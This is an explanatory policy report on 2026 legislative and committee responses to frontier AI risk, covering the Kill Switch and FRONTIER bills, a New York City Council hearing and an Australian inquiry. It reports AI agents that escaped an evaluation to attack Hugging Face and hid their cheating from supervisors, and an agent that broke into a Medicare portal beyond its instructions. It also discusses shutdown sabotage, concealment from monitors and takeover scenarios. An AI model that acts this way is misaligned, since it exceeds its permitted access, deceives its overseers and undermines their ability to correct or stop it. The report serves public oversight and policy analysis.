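Members introduced three substantial bills on frontier risk between July and September 2026.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | H.R. 9917 | H.R. 9925 | S. 5493 and H.R. 10538 |
| Lead sponsors | Ted Lieu (Democrat), Nathaniel Moran (Republican) | Jay Obernolte (Republican), Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Bernie Sanders (independent), Greg Casar (Democrat) |
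| Computing threshold | More than $100 million at US cloud prices | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | At least 10<sup>25</sup> operations |
| Main mechanism | Shutdown orders after an incident | Published safety frameworks, audits and temporary emergency orders | A ban on superintelligence and a pause on advanced development |
| Who would enforce it | Department of Homeland Security | Department of Commerce | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence |
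| Heaviest penalty | $20 million a day | $10 million per violation per day, with criminal penalties for wilful breaches | 20 years in prison |
| Where it went | House Homeland Security Committee | House Energy and Commerce, and House Science | Senate Commerce, and House Oversight |

The Kill Switch Act was still in the Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026). Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act at the start of December. AP still described the ban as a proposal on 4 December. Any of the three that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will expire, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

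The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) takes up Russell's 2023 proposal, but it would leave the switch with the company and let the government order its use. The act would apply to companies that offer a sufficiently expensive system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. It would require them to be able to stop the system from running, cut off some or all of its users, and shut it down altogether.

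A company would have 15 days to report a "covered incident" after learning of it. The bill lists four kinds:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended behaviour that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage
- a system's concealment of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a loss-of-control scenario, in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

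Once Homeland Security determined that an incident had occurred, it could order the company to act in proportion to the danger, up to a full shutdown. The company would have to preserve the model and its activity records, warn users, and confirm that it had complied, which officials would then check. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. Fines would be up to $2 million a day for ordinary violations and up to $20 million for defying an order.

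The department can issue the order only after an incident outside testing, so test results suggesting that a model would resist being shut down would not be enough. The 15-day deadline is also long for a system that might be copying itself to other computers.

### Would the Kill Switch Act have covered the Hugging Face attack?

Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, and Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) linked the two. But the draft on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, about a week before the disclosure, so the sponsors did not write it with this case in mind, and its text fits the case badly.

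OpenAI would almost certainly meet the size tests, because it sells expensive models on a large scale. The agents' behaviour also looks like a covered incident. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), they were looking for answers to their assignment, tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were violating their supervisors' instructions. That resembles both concealment and the pursuit of an unintended goal, neither of which requires deaths or a minimum amount of damage.

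But an incident counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system, or having it attack something, to find its weaknesses. Broadband Breakfast reports that OpenAI said the breach occurred during an internal evaluation that prompted models to pursue advanced exploitation. A lawyer for the government could argue that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a "controlled environment", and that the environment stopped being controlled when the agents reached the open internet. A lawyer for OpenAI would point to "other structured testing", which the bill leaves undefined, because the evaluation was plainly structured even though its containment failed.

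The company had not released the model either. Broadband Breakfast reads the bill as covering only systems offered to third parties, though the wording is less clear. In the text from the U.S. House of Representatives, a covered company must offer "such technology" to others and earn its revenue from it, which suggests that the covered system must be the one offered. But the text defines covered technology by the cost of the computing alone, so one could argue that a company covered because of its public products must also answer for an unreleased model.

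As written, the bill would probably not have required OpenAI to report the attack, and a shutdown order would have ended up in court. The exclusion is sensible in purpose, because researchers deliberately provoke bad behaviour, as Anthropic did in its blackmail experiment, and having to report every such result could discourage them from running these tests. An amendment could keep the exclusion but end it as soon as a test affects anyone outside the test.

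### Audits, and a ban

The FRONTIER Act would reach further inside companies, with duties that increase with a developer's size, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Anyone who trains a frontier model would have to publish a report on its capabilities and risks before or when deploying it, and tell the government about critical safety incidents. Developers with at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years and more than $50 million in revenue would also have to publish a safety framework, follow it, and pay for a yearly independent audit. The largest, with at least $10 billion in spending and more than $5 billion in revenue, would have to give a government-licensed verification organisation continuing access to their records. If that organisation concluded that a catastrophe was imminent, it would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce.

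The secretary could then suspend the development, release or internal use of a model. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and the government would have to justify the order. This comes close to the outside checks that Altman and Amodei wanted in 2023, but it would not require permission for every new model.

The U.S. House of Representatives' bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would probably have worked better in the Hugging Face case. It counts "loss of control" of a model as a critical safety incident even during testing, because its testing exception applies only to deception. It would also require safety frameworks to cover internal use. But its definitions section does not define loss of control, so OpenAI might have argued that it never lost control.

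The bill defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, a far lower bar than in the surveys of experts. A developer's safeguards would be acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each, so the bill sets no upper limit on the risk. An auditor who expected a model to cure several cancers could accept a sizeable chance of disaster, while one who shared Christiano's fears might reject every advanced model. Auditors would have to settle a question on which published estimates range from almost zero to almost certain.

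Sanders and Casar's bill would prohibit superintelligence. According to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, the bill defines this as AI that surpasses human abilities across most fields, or that can act to destroy or disempower humanity. Until a new department had staff and safety rules in place, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a model above a computing threshold, or release one that was not already public. GPT-4 probably passed that threshold in 2023, so the pause would affect a wide range of ordinary commercial models. People who recklessly broke certain rules could go to prison. In their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar also promise a "corporate death penalty".

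When the pause ended, developers would have to submit plans before they started work and get approval before release. These rules are stricter than the licence Altman wanted in 2023 and called disastrous two years later. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes a further ban on "precursor characteristics", including the ability to deceive humans or to help design weapons of mass destruction. Models have already deceived people in experiments, so the clause, read literally, could outlaw some systems that companies sell today. Casar acknowledged that some people in the industry oppose a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. The bill would direct the new department to seek one, but the domestic pause would not depend on it. The Alliance for Secure AI, which wants Congress to act, praised the sponsors but called for "a more measured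 approach".

### Why the bills stall

Jurisdiction over the subject is split among committees. The House versions of the three bills went to four committees, each with its own chair, staff and priorities. Before a bill goes to the whole House, a committee must normally hold a markup, a session in which members amend the bill and vote on it. Even modest proposals get stuck at this stage. Saunders and the other insiders who testified in 2024 asked for whistleblower protections. A bill to provide them went to the House Education and Workforce Committee in May 2025 but had not had a markup by late November 2026.

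Members also disagree about preemption, the power of a federal law to override state laws on the same subject. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would stop states from adding obligations on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. This would affect California's SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois, among others. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office promised developers a single national standard in a statement, in which co-sponsor Scott Franklin of Florida said the bill spared smaller companies "one-size-fits-all mandates". An earlier draft from June would have overridden state laws on model development for only three years, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

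Lieu would accept a federal law that sets a floor for state rules, but not a ceiling that blocks stricter ones. With a floor, a state could still require developers to report an accident within a day, even if the federal deadline was longer. In November Trahan proposed turning her bill into a floor. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the change. Her version would also require companies to disclose any use of AI to build new models with little human involvement, and to have that use audited.

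The benefit of a federal law for companies is a single standard. If Trahan removes it, they will have less reason to accept the audits. *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, in the Washington Examiner, describes complaints that industry already had about the auditing and data-sharing rules in the June draft. But if she keeps the single standard, many Democrats will see the law as weakening the country's only binding rules on frontier models.

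Congress also had little time. When it returned from its summer recess on 14 September, the House had four legislative days left before members went home to campaign, according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*. Speaker Mike Johnson opposed emergency action, arguing that it would lose the race with China. He also said Congress was "less qualified" to write the rules than the people building the technology, as quoted in Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Wait for Disaster to Strike'*. Lieu still hoped in November to pass his bill before the new Congress began. Restrictions on chip sales to China had a better chance, because leaders of both parties supported adding them to the defence bill that Congress passes every year.

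President Trump could veto any bill Congress passes. His Executive Order 14409 rules out compulsory licensing before a model's release, according to The Standard. Congress would need two-thirds of the vote in each chamber to override a veto, which is 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes.

### What the midterms changed, and the dispute over a new committee

Democrats won both chambers on 3 November 2026, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. To override a veto, they would still need the votes of about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. They would need four Republican senators to end a filibuster, the delaying tactic that normally makes 60 votes necessary. But their majorities let them choose committee chairs, schedule hearings and issue subpoenas.

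In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. Lau and colleagues see this as a mandate to address AI policy. But the poll combined AI with data centres, so a voter angry about electricity bills could give the same answer as one afraid of extinction. Democrats also gained six governorships, and new state laws would make the dispute over federal preemption more important.

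The party then argued about which committee should handle the subject. Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona had asked for a select committee, a special panel outside the permanent ones, on 9 September, and Senator Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico made the same request two weeks later. *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* (Keith, 2026) quotes Luján's argument that AI "does not fit neatly within a single policy lane". He thought working groups could educate lawmakers but could not build expertise or oversee an industry for years.

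While Schumer and Van Hollen were competing to lead the new majority, John Hickenlooper of Colorado used the contest to press the idea. In a letter to both men on 19 November, before he had said whom he would support, Hickenlooper (2026) asked for a "day-one plan for responsible regulation" and a select committee with real power and resources. He also suggested that the Senate consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems make themselves more capable without human help. Beall and Clark had discussed almost the same limit before the House committee on China in 2025.

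Van Hollen answered three days later. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Regulation Emerges as Key Issue in Chris Van Hollen's Bid*, he promised to pursue basic safety legislation within his first 100 days and wanted companies to be liable for risks from models they use only internally. Such a rule would address the gap that the Hugging Face attack exposed. He preferred a joint House-Senate committee. *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader* (Giella, 2026) adds that he wanted to revive the Office of Technology Assessment, the expert agency that Congress closed in 1995. He also endorsed a rule change that would give some bipartisan bills a quick vote if they had the support of two-thirds of senators, the share needed to override a veto in the Senate.

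In *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, the Center for American Progress, a think tank with close ties to Democrats, supported a joint panel on the narrower ground that the danger from automated AI research was too urgent for Congress to leave to its usual procedures.

Cruz said that taking the issue away from his committee and others "makes no sense", WFTV reported, although he hoped the parties could agree on catastrophic risk in the next Congress. His objection was partly about his own power, but incoming Democratic chairs shared the worry, and some in the House lobbied against a select panel. Ron Wyden of Oregon, the incoming Finance Committee chair, wanted to see the details first. Sanders supported Van Hollen for leader but did not immediately endorse a new committee. Earlier working groups and special committees had produced little beyond basic proposals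 and roadmaps, according to the Wall Street Journal report in the Hindustan Times.

Luján and Van Hollen both promised that a new panel would complement the existing committees. That makes it easier to create, but bills would still go to the same chairs. The House committee on China, for example, can hold hearings and make recommendations, but other committees handle the legislation. A new panel could still employ specialists and follow up on a company's answers, which no committee now does full time. To remove the bottleneck, however, it would need authority to write bills and send them to the floor, and the chairs have strong reasons to resist that.

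Democrats re-elected Schumer on 1 December. He had not said whether he wanted a new committee, and AP reported three days later that lawmakers had not decided.

### What hearings achieved without a law

Hearings have produced useful disclosures, including Amodei's account of Google's stake in Anthropic and Saunders's account of weak security at OpenAI. But no hearing prompted the most important disclosure of 2026. In July, OpenAI revealed its role in the Hugging Face attack, and Hawley did not announce his investigation until September. He could still obtain documents that OpenAI left out of its own account.

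An upcoming hearing can affect a company's behavior. Ahead of Huang's testimony in December 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips were. The hearing was only one of several reasons to act, since officials had also tightened the export rules in November and blacklisted Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer suspected of helping restricted chips reach China. The concern was Chinese access to chips rather than extinction.

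Hearings may also influence what Congress discusses, but the sponsors of the 2026 bills mostly credit other events. Sanders cited the Hugging Face attack when he announced his ban, as did Don Beyer of Virginia and nine colleagues from both parties when they urged House leaders to legislate. The Office of Rep. Whitesides describes another bill, which would monitor AI systems that improve themselves, as a direct response to the employees' July statement. In March, before these events, Sanders had proposed halting the construction of new data centres. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) bases its findings on public statements by industry leaders, which they could have made without a hearing.

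The strongest evidence that hearings have influence is the framework that Blumenthal and Hawley published in September 2023, about six weeks after their second hearing. It included the licensing requirement that several of their witnesses had requested. Moran's later actions also suggest that hearings have influence, although he may already have been worried before the hearing in June 2025, when he asked Beall and Clark where the red line should be and got an answer on the record. A year later he co-sponsored the Kill Switch Act, and in November 2026 he became a co-chair of a new House caucus on AI safety, which plans to investigate serious AI failures and brief Congress on them.

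From January, Democratic committee chairs will be able to demand much more information. Their allies want them to find out whether AI companies have reported safety incidents honestly, and party leaders have promised to investigate Nvidia and the Trump administration's chip sales. Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts joked on election night about how many subpoenas there would be.

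## What have legislatures outside Congress asked and found?

Other legislatures have taken up extinction risk, some before Congress did. In January 2023, months before Altman first appeared in the Senate, Michael Cohen, an Oxford doctoral student, told a British House of Commons committee that superhuman AI could kill everyone. On 5 October 2026, the New York City Council took sworn testimony from four leading developers. The next day, an Australian parliamentary committee questioned OpenAI about an agent that had broken into a government website.

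### How New York got the companies to testify

Julie Menin, the Council's speaker, wrote to the heads of five companies in mid-September and asked them to take part in a hearing on AI safety. Meta agreed. Stan (2026), in *'These firms owe it to the public'*, reports that Google and Anthropic had declined by the deadline of 25 September, so Menin authorised subpoenas for every company except Meta. OpenAI and Google accepted that Sunday. Anthropic did not accept until late that night, a few hours before its subpoena was due. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had not answered, and the Council subpoenaed it on Monday.

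Menin had never used this power before, according to Tissera (2026), in *The City Council has subpoenaed Elon Musk's SpaceXAI*. SpaceXAI's parent, SpaceX, offered in a letter to work with the city but declined to attend, according to CBS News' *New York City Council holds landmark AI oversight hearing*. Menin said she would ask a judge to enforce the subpoena. By 13 October, SpaceX had agreed to testify on 16 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *SpaceX Agrees to Testify to NYC Council on AI Safety After Subpoena* (2026).

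Congress relies on federal prosecutors to punish defiance, but the Council can go directly to the New York State Supreme Court, which is a trial court despite its name. The threat of doing so was enough to secure compliance.

But the subpoena to SpaceXAI allowed Musk to send someone else, and no chief executive testified in October. Anthropic sent Logan Graham, who leads the team that tests its models for dangerous abilities. OpenAI, Google and Meta sent policy staff. Witnesses from all four companies appeared by video.

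### What three former insiders told the Council

All 51 members met for the hearing as a Committee of the Whole. It lasted just over ten hours and had 106 speakers, according to *NYC Council hearing transcripts*, a public archive run by BetaNYC, a civic technology group whose director spoke at the hearing. The city called it the first hearing of its kind in the world, which is hard to reconcile with the Senate's 2023 sessions. Stan reports the Council's more modest claim that no major AI company had testified publicly under oath since the recent incidents with their models.

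Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic had set off the alarm in September, said it was "more likely than not that humanity loses control" of AI on the current path, and that this could end in extinction. He did not give a probability for extinction itself. According to the South Korean site OhmyNews, he told members that there had been milestones for building an automated AI researcher by about 2027 or 2028, after which humans would have a much smaller part in the work. He wanted frontier development to slow down. In testimony quoted in The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*, he said kill switches might help in the short term, but he did not expect them to be enough for long.

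Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who runs the AI Futures Project, spoke about who would notice if something went wrong. He read out a message from a current OpenAI researcher who barely looked at raw code any more and found it hard to question the models' explanations of their own work. Kokotajlo expected AI to do all the research by itself within one to three years, leaving people in the position of a company's board of directors, who know mostly what the managers tell them.

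This matters for the sceptics' argument that monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour in time, because monitoring does little good if the people doing it rely on the system's own account of its behaviour. One researcher's message is weak evidence about a whole company, but an investigator could check the claim by asking OpenAI how much of its code and monitoring records a person reads.

Menin asked how the city should weigh safety against the race with China. Alex Turner, formerly a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, answered that "China is not our only potential adversary". He said American companies were probably building another one at home, misaligned AI, which pursues aims people did not intend. The exchange appears in *AI researcher warns 'we are racing to build and grow our own* (2026), a CNBC report reprinted by Ya Libnan. Beall had made much the same distinction to the House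 committee on China in 2025.

Turner put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly one in three and described himself as relatively optimistic by the industry's standards. His figure, like Coxon's, is not an estimate of the chance of extinction. He said AI systems could do harm through hacking, blackmail, engineered diseases or armed drones, and could take over infrastructure and parts of government. By the time people tried to switch them off, he said, it would be too late. AI hacking has already happened outside the laboratory and blackmail has happened in staged tests, but no AI system has come close to seizing a government.

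### Can a company put a number on catastrophe?

Menin asked each company to "quantify the risk posed by AI in the worst case catastrophic scenario". Morgan Dwyer, OpenAI's head of policy development and operations, said she did not know, and that it did not matter whether the chance was 1%, 10% or 20%. "None of these levels is remotely acceptable," she said, as quoted in KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026). Menin called the answer "flippant at best" and concluded that none of the four companies could quantify the risk.

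Nobody has a reliable way to calculate this probability, so "I don't know" was an honest answer. The rest of Dwyer's reply is harder to defend. If even a 1% chance is unacceptable, a company that keeps training more powerful models must believe the chance is lower, and then the percentage matters a great deal. The companies probably also had a legal reason to be vague, since a number given under oath could be cited in a lawsuit. Evan Hubinger had given a number in September, but he was speaking for himself, not for Anthropic.

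Dwyer also said that OpenAI should not train a model unless the company could make "an extremely strong case" that people could keep the model under control. Council members could have learned more from this test than from percentages. They could have requested the written case for OpenAI's latest model and asked who outside the company had reviewed it, and what predictions the equivalent document had made about the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

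Other questions drew little information. Menin asked who would be liable if a model caused serious financial harm or death, and was visibly frustrated by the replies. Google's Alice Friend said that what is illegal without AI is still illegal with it. That does not settle who would be liable when nobody intended the harm. Dugan's *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails* describes questions about researchers whom OpenAI had reportedly fired for sharing information about rogue agents. Dwyer said that she had not been involved and did not know whether that was why they were fired, though she was sure the company had strong policies against retaliation.

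Much the same happened when SpaceXAI finally testified on 16 October. Devin Kim, a former employee who says the company fired him for raising safety concerns, told the Council's technology committee that only three of the company's 200 technical staff had worked on safety training. BKReader's *NYC Council Holds Follow-Up AI Safety Hearing on SpaceXAI* reports that the company's witness, a manager of government affairs, said under oath that she knew nothing about his dismissal or allegations. If a subpoena lets a company choose its witness, the company can send someone who does not know the answers.

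### What a city can do with the record

The Council was considering ten AI bills. The most ambitious would ban the sale or deployment of certain AI models in the city unless an outside body had validated them and a human operator could shut them down. Each violation could cost up to $25,000, according to Shore News Network's *New York City Council Says AI Existential Threat*. Other bills would protect whistleblowers, let people sue over foreseeable misuse, and require disclosure of some safety incidents.

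A city can regulate what companies sell to its residents and what its own agencies buy, but it has much less power over how a company trains a model in another state. The models that attacked Hugging Face escaped during testing, so a rule about deployment in New York would not have applied to them. The fines are also small compared with the $20 million a day in Lieu and Moran's federal bill, and Congress could override a city's rules along with a state's. Menin hoped New York would set an example. The transcript may be more useful than the bills, because anyone suing a developer, or preparing to question one in Congress, can now compare the developer's later claims with what its staff said under oath.

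By 20 October the Council was still considering its proposals. In November it voted 44 to 5 to pass a ban on surveillance pricing, a more familiar harm. Common Dreams' *New York City Fights 'Predatory Corporate Tactics' With Ban on Surveillance Pricing* says the law will bar businesses from using personal data to charge customers different prices for the same goods. A city agency can investigate complaints and fine shops under this law, but it could not easily do the same to a California laboratory that had lost control of a model.

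### What did OpenAI admit in Australia?

The Australian parliament's joint committee on artificial intelligence had a specific event to ask about. In the early hours of 19 June 2026, Sydney time, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one government institute, then turned to a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance system. It broke in and took both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out what happened next:

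| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the Medicare statistics portal |
| 12 August | By this date OpenAI's security team has documented the breach, after a review of past training and test runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal |
| 11 September | The agency's staff find the email in a daily check |
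| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness in its system |
| 6 October | OpenAI testifies in Sydney |
| 23 November | The government releases almost 100 pages of emails and texts |

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, opened with an apology. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), he said that the company's models had accessed Australian government websites "in ways they were not directed to" and that the company should have responded better. He told the committee that OpenAI had learned to inform people early, "even with partial information", and would now notify those affected immediately, review its agents' tests back to November 2025 and monitor new models more closely during training. He also supported a legal duty to report such breaches. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full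 public glare* adds that Altman had declined to appear.

OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, and Kwon called the breach accidental and "not super sophisticated". That is reassuring about the harm but less so about Australia's defences, because the agent got through them without being told to attack anything.

This questioning differed from that in New York, although OpenAI faced both a day apart. Dwyer could say that she did not know the probability of catastrophe, whereas Kwon, asked about a breach, had to account for dates and decisions that other people could check. OpenAI sent its email about four weeks after documenting the breach, well past the 15-day deadline in Lieu and Moran's bill, though the bill may not have covered tests.

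Government documents released seven weeks after the hearing, at Senator Fatima Payman's request, show that the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI's email. OpenAI was at fault for some of that delay because it had written to an address meant for tips from the public. The rest of the delay occurred inside the Australian government.

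A concrete incident also narrows members' attention to preventing a repeat. Mandatory reporting is a sensible answer for breaches that a company notices and a government can repair. OpenAI noticed this breach nearly two months late, and only because the Hugging Face attack had led it to search its records. Reporting would do little about a system that successfully hid its actions or a first failure too large to reverse. Even so, the case gave the Australian government another argument for the AI safety law it plans to introduce in 2027.

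### How have British committees judged extinction risk?

British committees have gone further than either of these hearings by publishing conclusions about extinction. The Commons science committee, which had heard Cohen's warning, issued an interim report on AI governance in August 2023. It listed twelve challenges, starting with bias and privacy and ending with existential risk. The members did not estimate the probability of that risk, but they noted that some people see AI as a major threat to human life, and reasoned that if this is possible, governance has to include protection for national security. They asked for a short AI bill in the government's next programme of legislation.

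The government did not include one. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said in October 2023 that Britain would not "rush to regulate". He accepted that in the most extreme and unlikely case humanity could lose control of AI completely, but he told people not to lose sleep over it. He preferred to build a government institute that could test models, and to host the summit at Bletchley.

In its final report, published in May 2024 just before a general election, the committee urged the next government to be ready to legislate if existing regulators' powers proved too weak. Labour won, and in July it promised to place requirements on developers of the most powerful models.

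In a February 2024 report on large language models, the House of Lords communications committee judged it almost certain that existential risks would not materialise within three years, and highly likely that they would not within ten. It considered a catastrophe that killed thousands of people in Britain unlikely within three years, but did not rule one out because nobody fully understood what the next generation of models would be able to do. The committee also thought the government had focused too narrowly on the most extreme risks, and wanted it to give more attention to immediate harms and to the technology's benefits.

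However, they asked the new institute to publish an assessment of the technical routes to catastrophe and the warning signs, and they wanted mandatory safety tests for the riskiest models. In its general policy on AI regulation, published four days after the report, the government accepted that the most capable systems would eventually need binding rules but said it was too early to write them.

The Lords' three-year forecasts expire in February 2027, and nothing had contradicted them by early December 2026. They are weak evidence about the longer term, since many people who fear extinction would have agreed that it was very unlikely before 2027. The committee also hoped that worry about existential risk would decline as people understood the technology better, but so far the worry has grown.

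In September 2026, more than two years after Labour promised an AI law, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both houses of Parliament, called for a wide-ranging AI bill and a single regulator. It argued that AI poses severe risks to human rights.

### Powers, expertise and the duty to reply

| | New York City Council | Australian joint committee | UK select committees |
|---|---|---|---|
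| Power to compel | Subpoena, enforceable in a state court | Can normally summon people in Australia, but has little hold over executives abroad | Can call for people and papers, but have no practical way to punish a refusal |
| Technical support | Council staff, who wrote a briefing paper | Parliament's research staff | Specialist advisers and a parliamentary science office |
| Must the government respond? | No | By convention, within three or six months, depending on the house | By convention, within two months |

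The power to compel witnesses mattered most in New York, where three of the companies agreed to appear only under threat of compulsion. OpenAI went to Sydney because it needed the Australian government's goodwill, but Altman himself could safely stay away. British committees also struggle to compel witnesses. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg repeatedly refused to appear before a Commons committee investigating disinformation, and suffered no penalty.

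British select committees have a right to expect an answer to their recommendations. A minister who rejects one has to give a reason in writing, and the committee can come back to it later. The Council can pass its own laws, which no select committee can do, but no state or federal official has to reply to it.

Legislatures are short of expertise. The Lords' adviser, the Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge, could help them judge competing claims about what language models can do, but an adviser cannot inspect a company's internal records. At the hearing in Sydney, Anthropic said it had reviewed its own transcripts and found no unauthorised contact with Australian government systems. The committee could not check this independently.

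## What have government commissions recommended, and who acted on it?

Five government commissions that reported between 2021 and 2025, four in the United States and one in France, dealt with advanced AI. Most gave extinction little attention. A working group in California took severe risks more seriously, and the state enacted a law on frontier models less than four months after the group's final report.

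### How a commission works

Whoever creates a commission decides what question it must answer and usually sets a deadline. Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in the defence act of 2018 and asked it how the United States should advance AI to meet its security needs. Senior members of six congressional committees chose twelve of the fifteen commissioners, and the secretaries of defence and commerce chose the rest. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, became chair. Other commissioners were senior people at Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. These members knew the technology well, but their companies sold computing services to the government, and the commission later urged the government to use much more AI.

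The commissioners and their staff then gather evidence, mostly from briefings, research and submissions. A 1972 law requires most federal advisory committees with outside members to meet in public. Schmidt's commission held closed meetings until EPIC, a privacy group, sued, and a federal judge ruled in 2020 that the law applied.

Nobody has a general duty to act on a commission's report, but a commission can improve its chances by making its ideas easy to adopt. Schmidt's commission wrote draft legislation that Congress could copy into its annual defence bills, and Congress used some of it. The commission also proposed that the government spend $32 billion a year on non-defence AI research, and Schumer's roadmap took its $32 billion figure from that proposal.

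| | Mandate | Members | Extinction or loss of control | Main recommendation | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Security Commission on AI (2018–21) | AI for US security and defence | 15, mostly from industry, research and government | Little on either; more on unreliable weapons and escalation | Prepare the armed forces for AI by 2025 and outspend China | Congress adopted many proposals |
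| US–China Economic and Security Review Commission (November 2024) | Security effects of trade with China | 12, chosen by party leaders in Congress | None in its main AI recommendation | A "Manhattan Project-like" programme for AGI | Congress did not create one |
| House AI task force (December 2024) | Guardrails and American leadership | 24 House members, half from each party | Very little | Step-by-step rules for each sector | No general AI law |
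| France's AI commission (March 2024) | Make France a leading AI country | 15, including researchers, executives and a trade unionist | Sceptical of catastrophe | About €5 billion a year of public investment for five years | Partial adoption, and a role in the Paris summit |
| California working group (June 2025) | Guardrails for generative AI | Three academic and policy leaders, with a team of scholars | Severe and possibly irreversible harm, with no estimate of its probability | Transparency and outside checks | SB 53, signed in September 2025 |

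### Why the security commissions wanted a race

Schmidt's commission published its final report in March 2021, before most politicians had heard of extinction risk from AI. It told Congress that America was "not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era". It mainly feared that China would overtake the United States. It wanted the US to stay at least two generations ahead of China in making advanced chips, and it opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons because it doubted that other countries would comply.

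The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 put about $52 billion into the American chip industry. The commission had argued for spending of this kind, but so had chipmakers, and voters had seen car factories run out of chips during a worldwide shortage. Congress would probably have subsidised the industry without the report. The commission's influence is easier to see in smaller provisions of the defence acts on hiring, training and the Pentagon's use of AI, which few others were asking for.

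The US–China commission went much further. Congress created it in 2000 as a permanent body to study how trade with China affects national security, and it reports every year. Its top recommendation in November 2024 was that Congress fund a programme devoted to "racing to and acquiring" AGI. The programme would give AI, cloud and data-centre companies multiyear contracts, and their suppliers would have to fill its orders before almost all others.

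The commission described AGI as a system that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, but it included no safety tests in the programme and did not say how people would control such a system. Critics also noted that it offered little evidence of a Chinese crash programme. The Manhattan Project is an awkward model because its scientists built a weapon that people could decide not to use, while Bengio and Russell had told the Senate a year earlier that nobody knew how to control a machine more capable than its makers.

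One of the strongest objections came from Schmidt himself. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper he and two co-authors published in March 2025, argued that an American Manhattan Project for AGI would alarm China and invite sabotage, because China would try to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. The argument is about security, so someone can accept it without believing that AI might escape human control.

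Congress never created the programme. In November 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of Energy to start the Genesis Mission, which uses AI and federal data to speed up scientific research. The order compared the mission's urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's. The commission had made the same comparison, but for a programme with a different goal. Companies were already racing towards AGI with private money, so a federal programme might have changed who controlled the work more than its speed.

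### What the House and French groups did with the question

The House task force had a broader mandate. Its 24 members produced 66 findings and 89 recommendations on subjects from farming to copyright. They wanted existing regulators to handle AI in their own sectors and Congress to legislate in small steps. They also explained that a federal law can set either a floor or a ceiling for state rules, a choice that later divided Lieu and Obernolte's allies.

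The task force's report hardly mentioned extinction. Obernolte and Lieu, who had led the task force, each sponsored a major bill on frontier risk in 2026, but neither the FRONTIER Act nor the Kill Switch Act follows from the report's recommendations. The two were more likely influenced by eighteen months of faster models, and perhaps by what they had learned about the subject. A task force of legislators has one advantage over a panel of outside experts, because its members stay in Congress and can legislate if they change their minds.

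The economist Philippe Aghion and Anne Bouverot, who chaired the board of a leading university, co-chaired France's commission. Its members included LeCun and the head of Mistral, France's best-known AI developer. The commission warned against both excessive pessimism and excessive optimism, and was much more worried about France becoming poorer and more dependent on foreign technology than about existential risk. That is unsurprising given LeCun's views and Mistral's interests. But the commission also proposed a world AI organisation to assess and oversee AI systems, so it did not want to leave AI entirely to the market.

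Bouverot later became President Macron's envoy for the Paris summit of February 2025, where the report's idea of an international fund for AI in the public interest became a foundation. The largest sums announced there came from private and foreign investors rather than the public budget the commission had asked for.

### From a veto to a law in California

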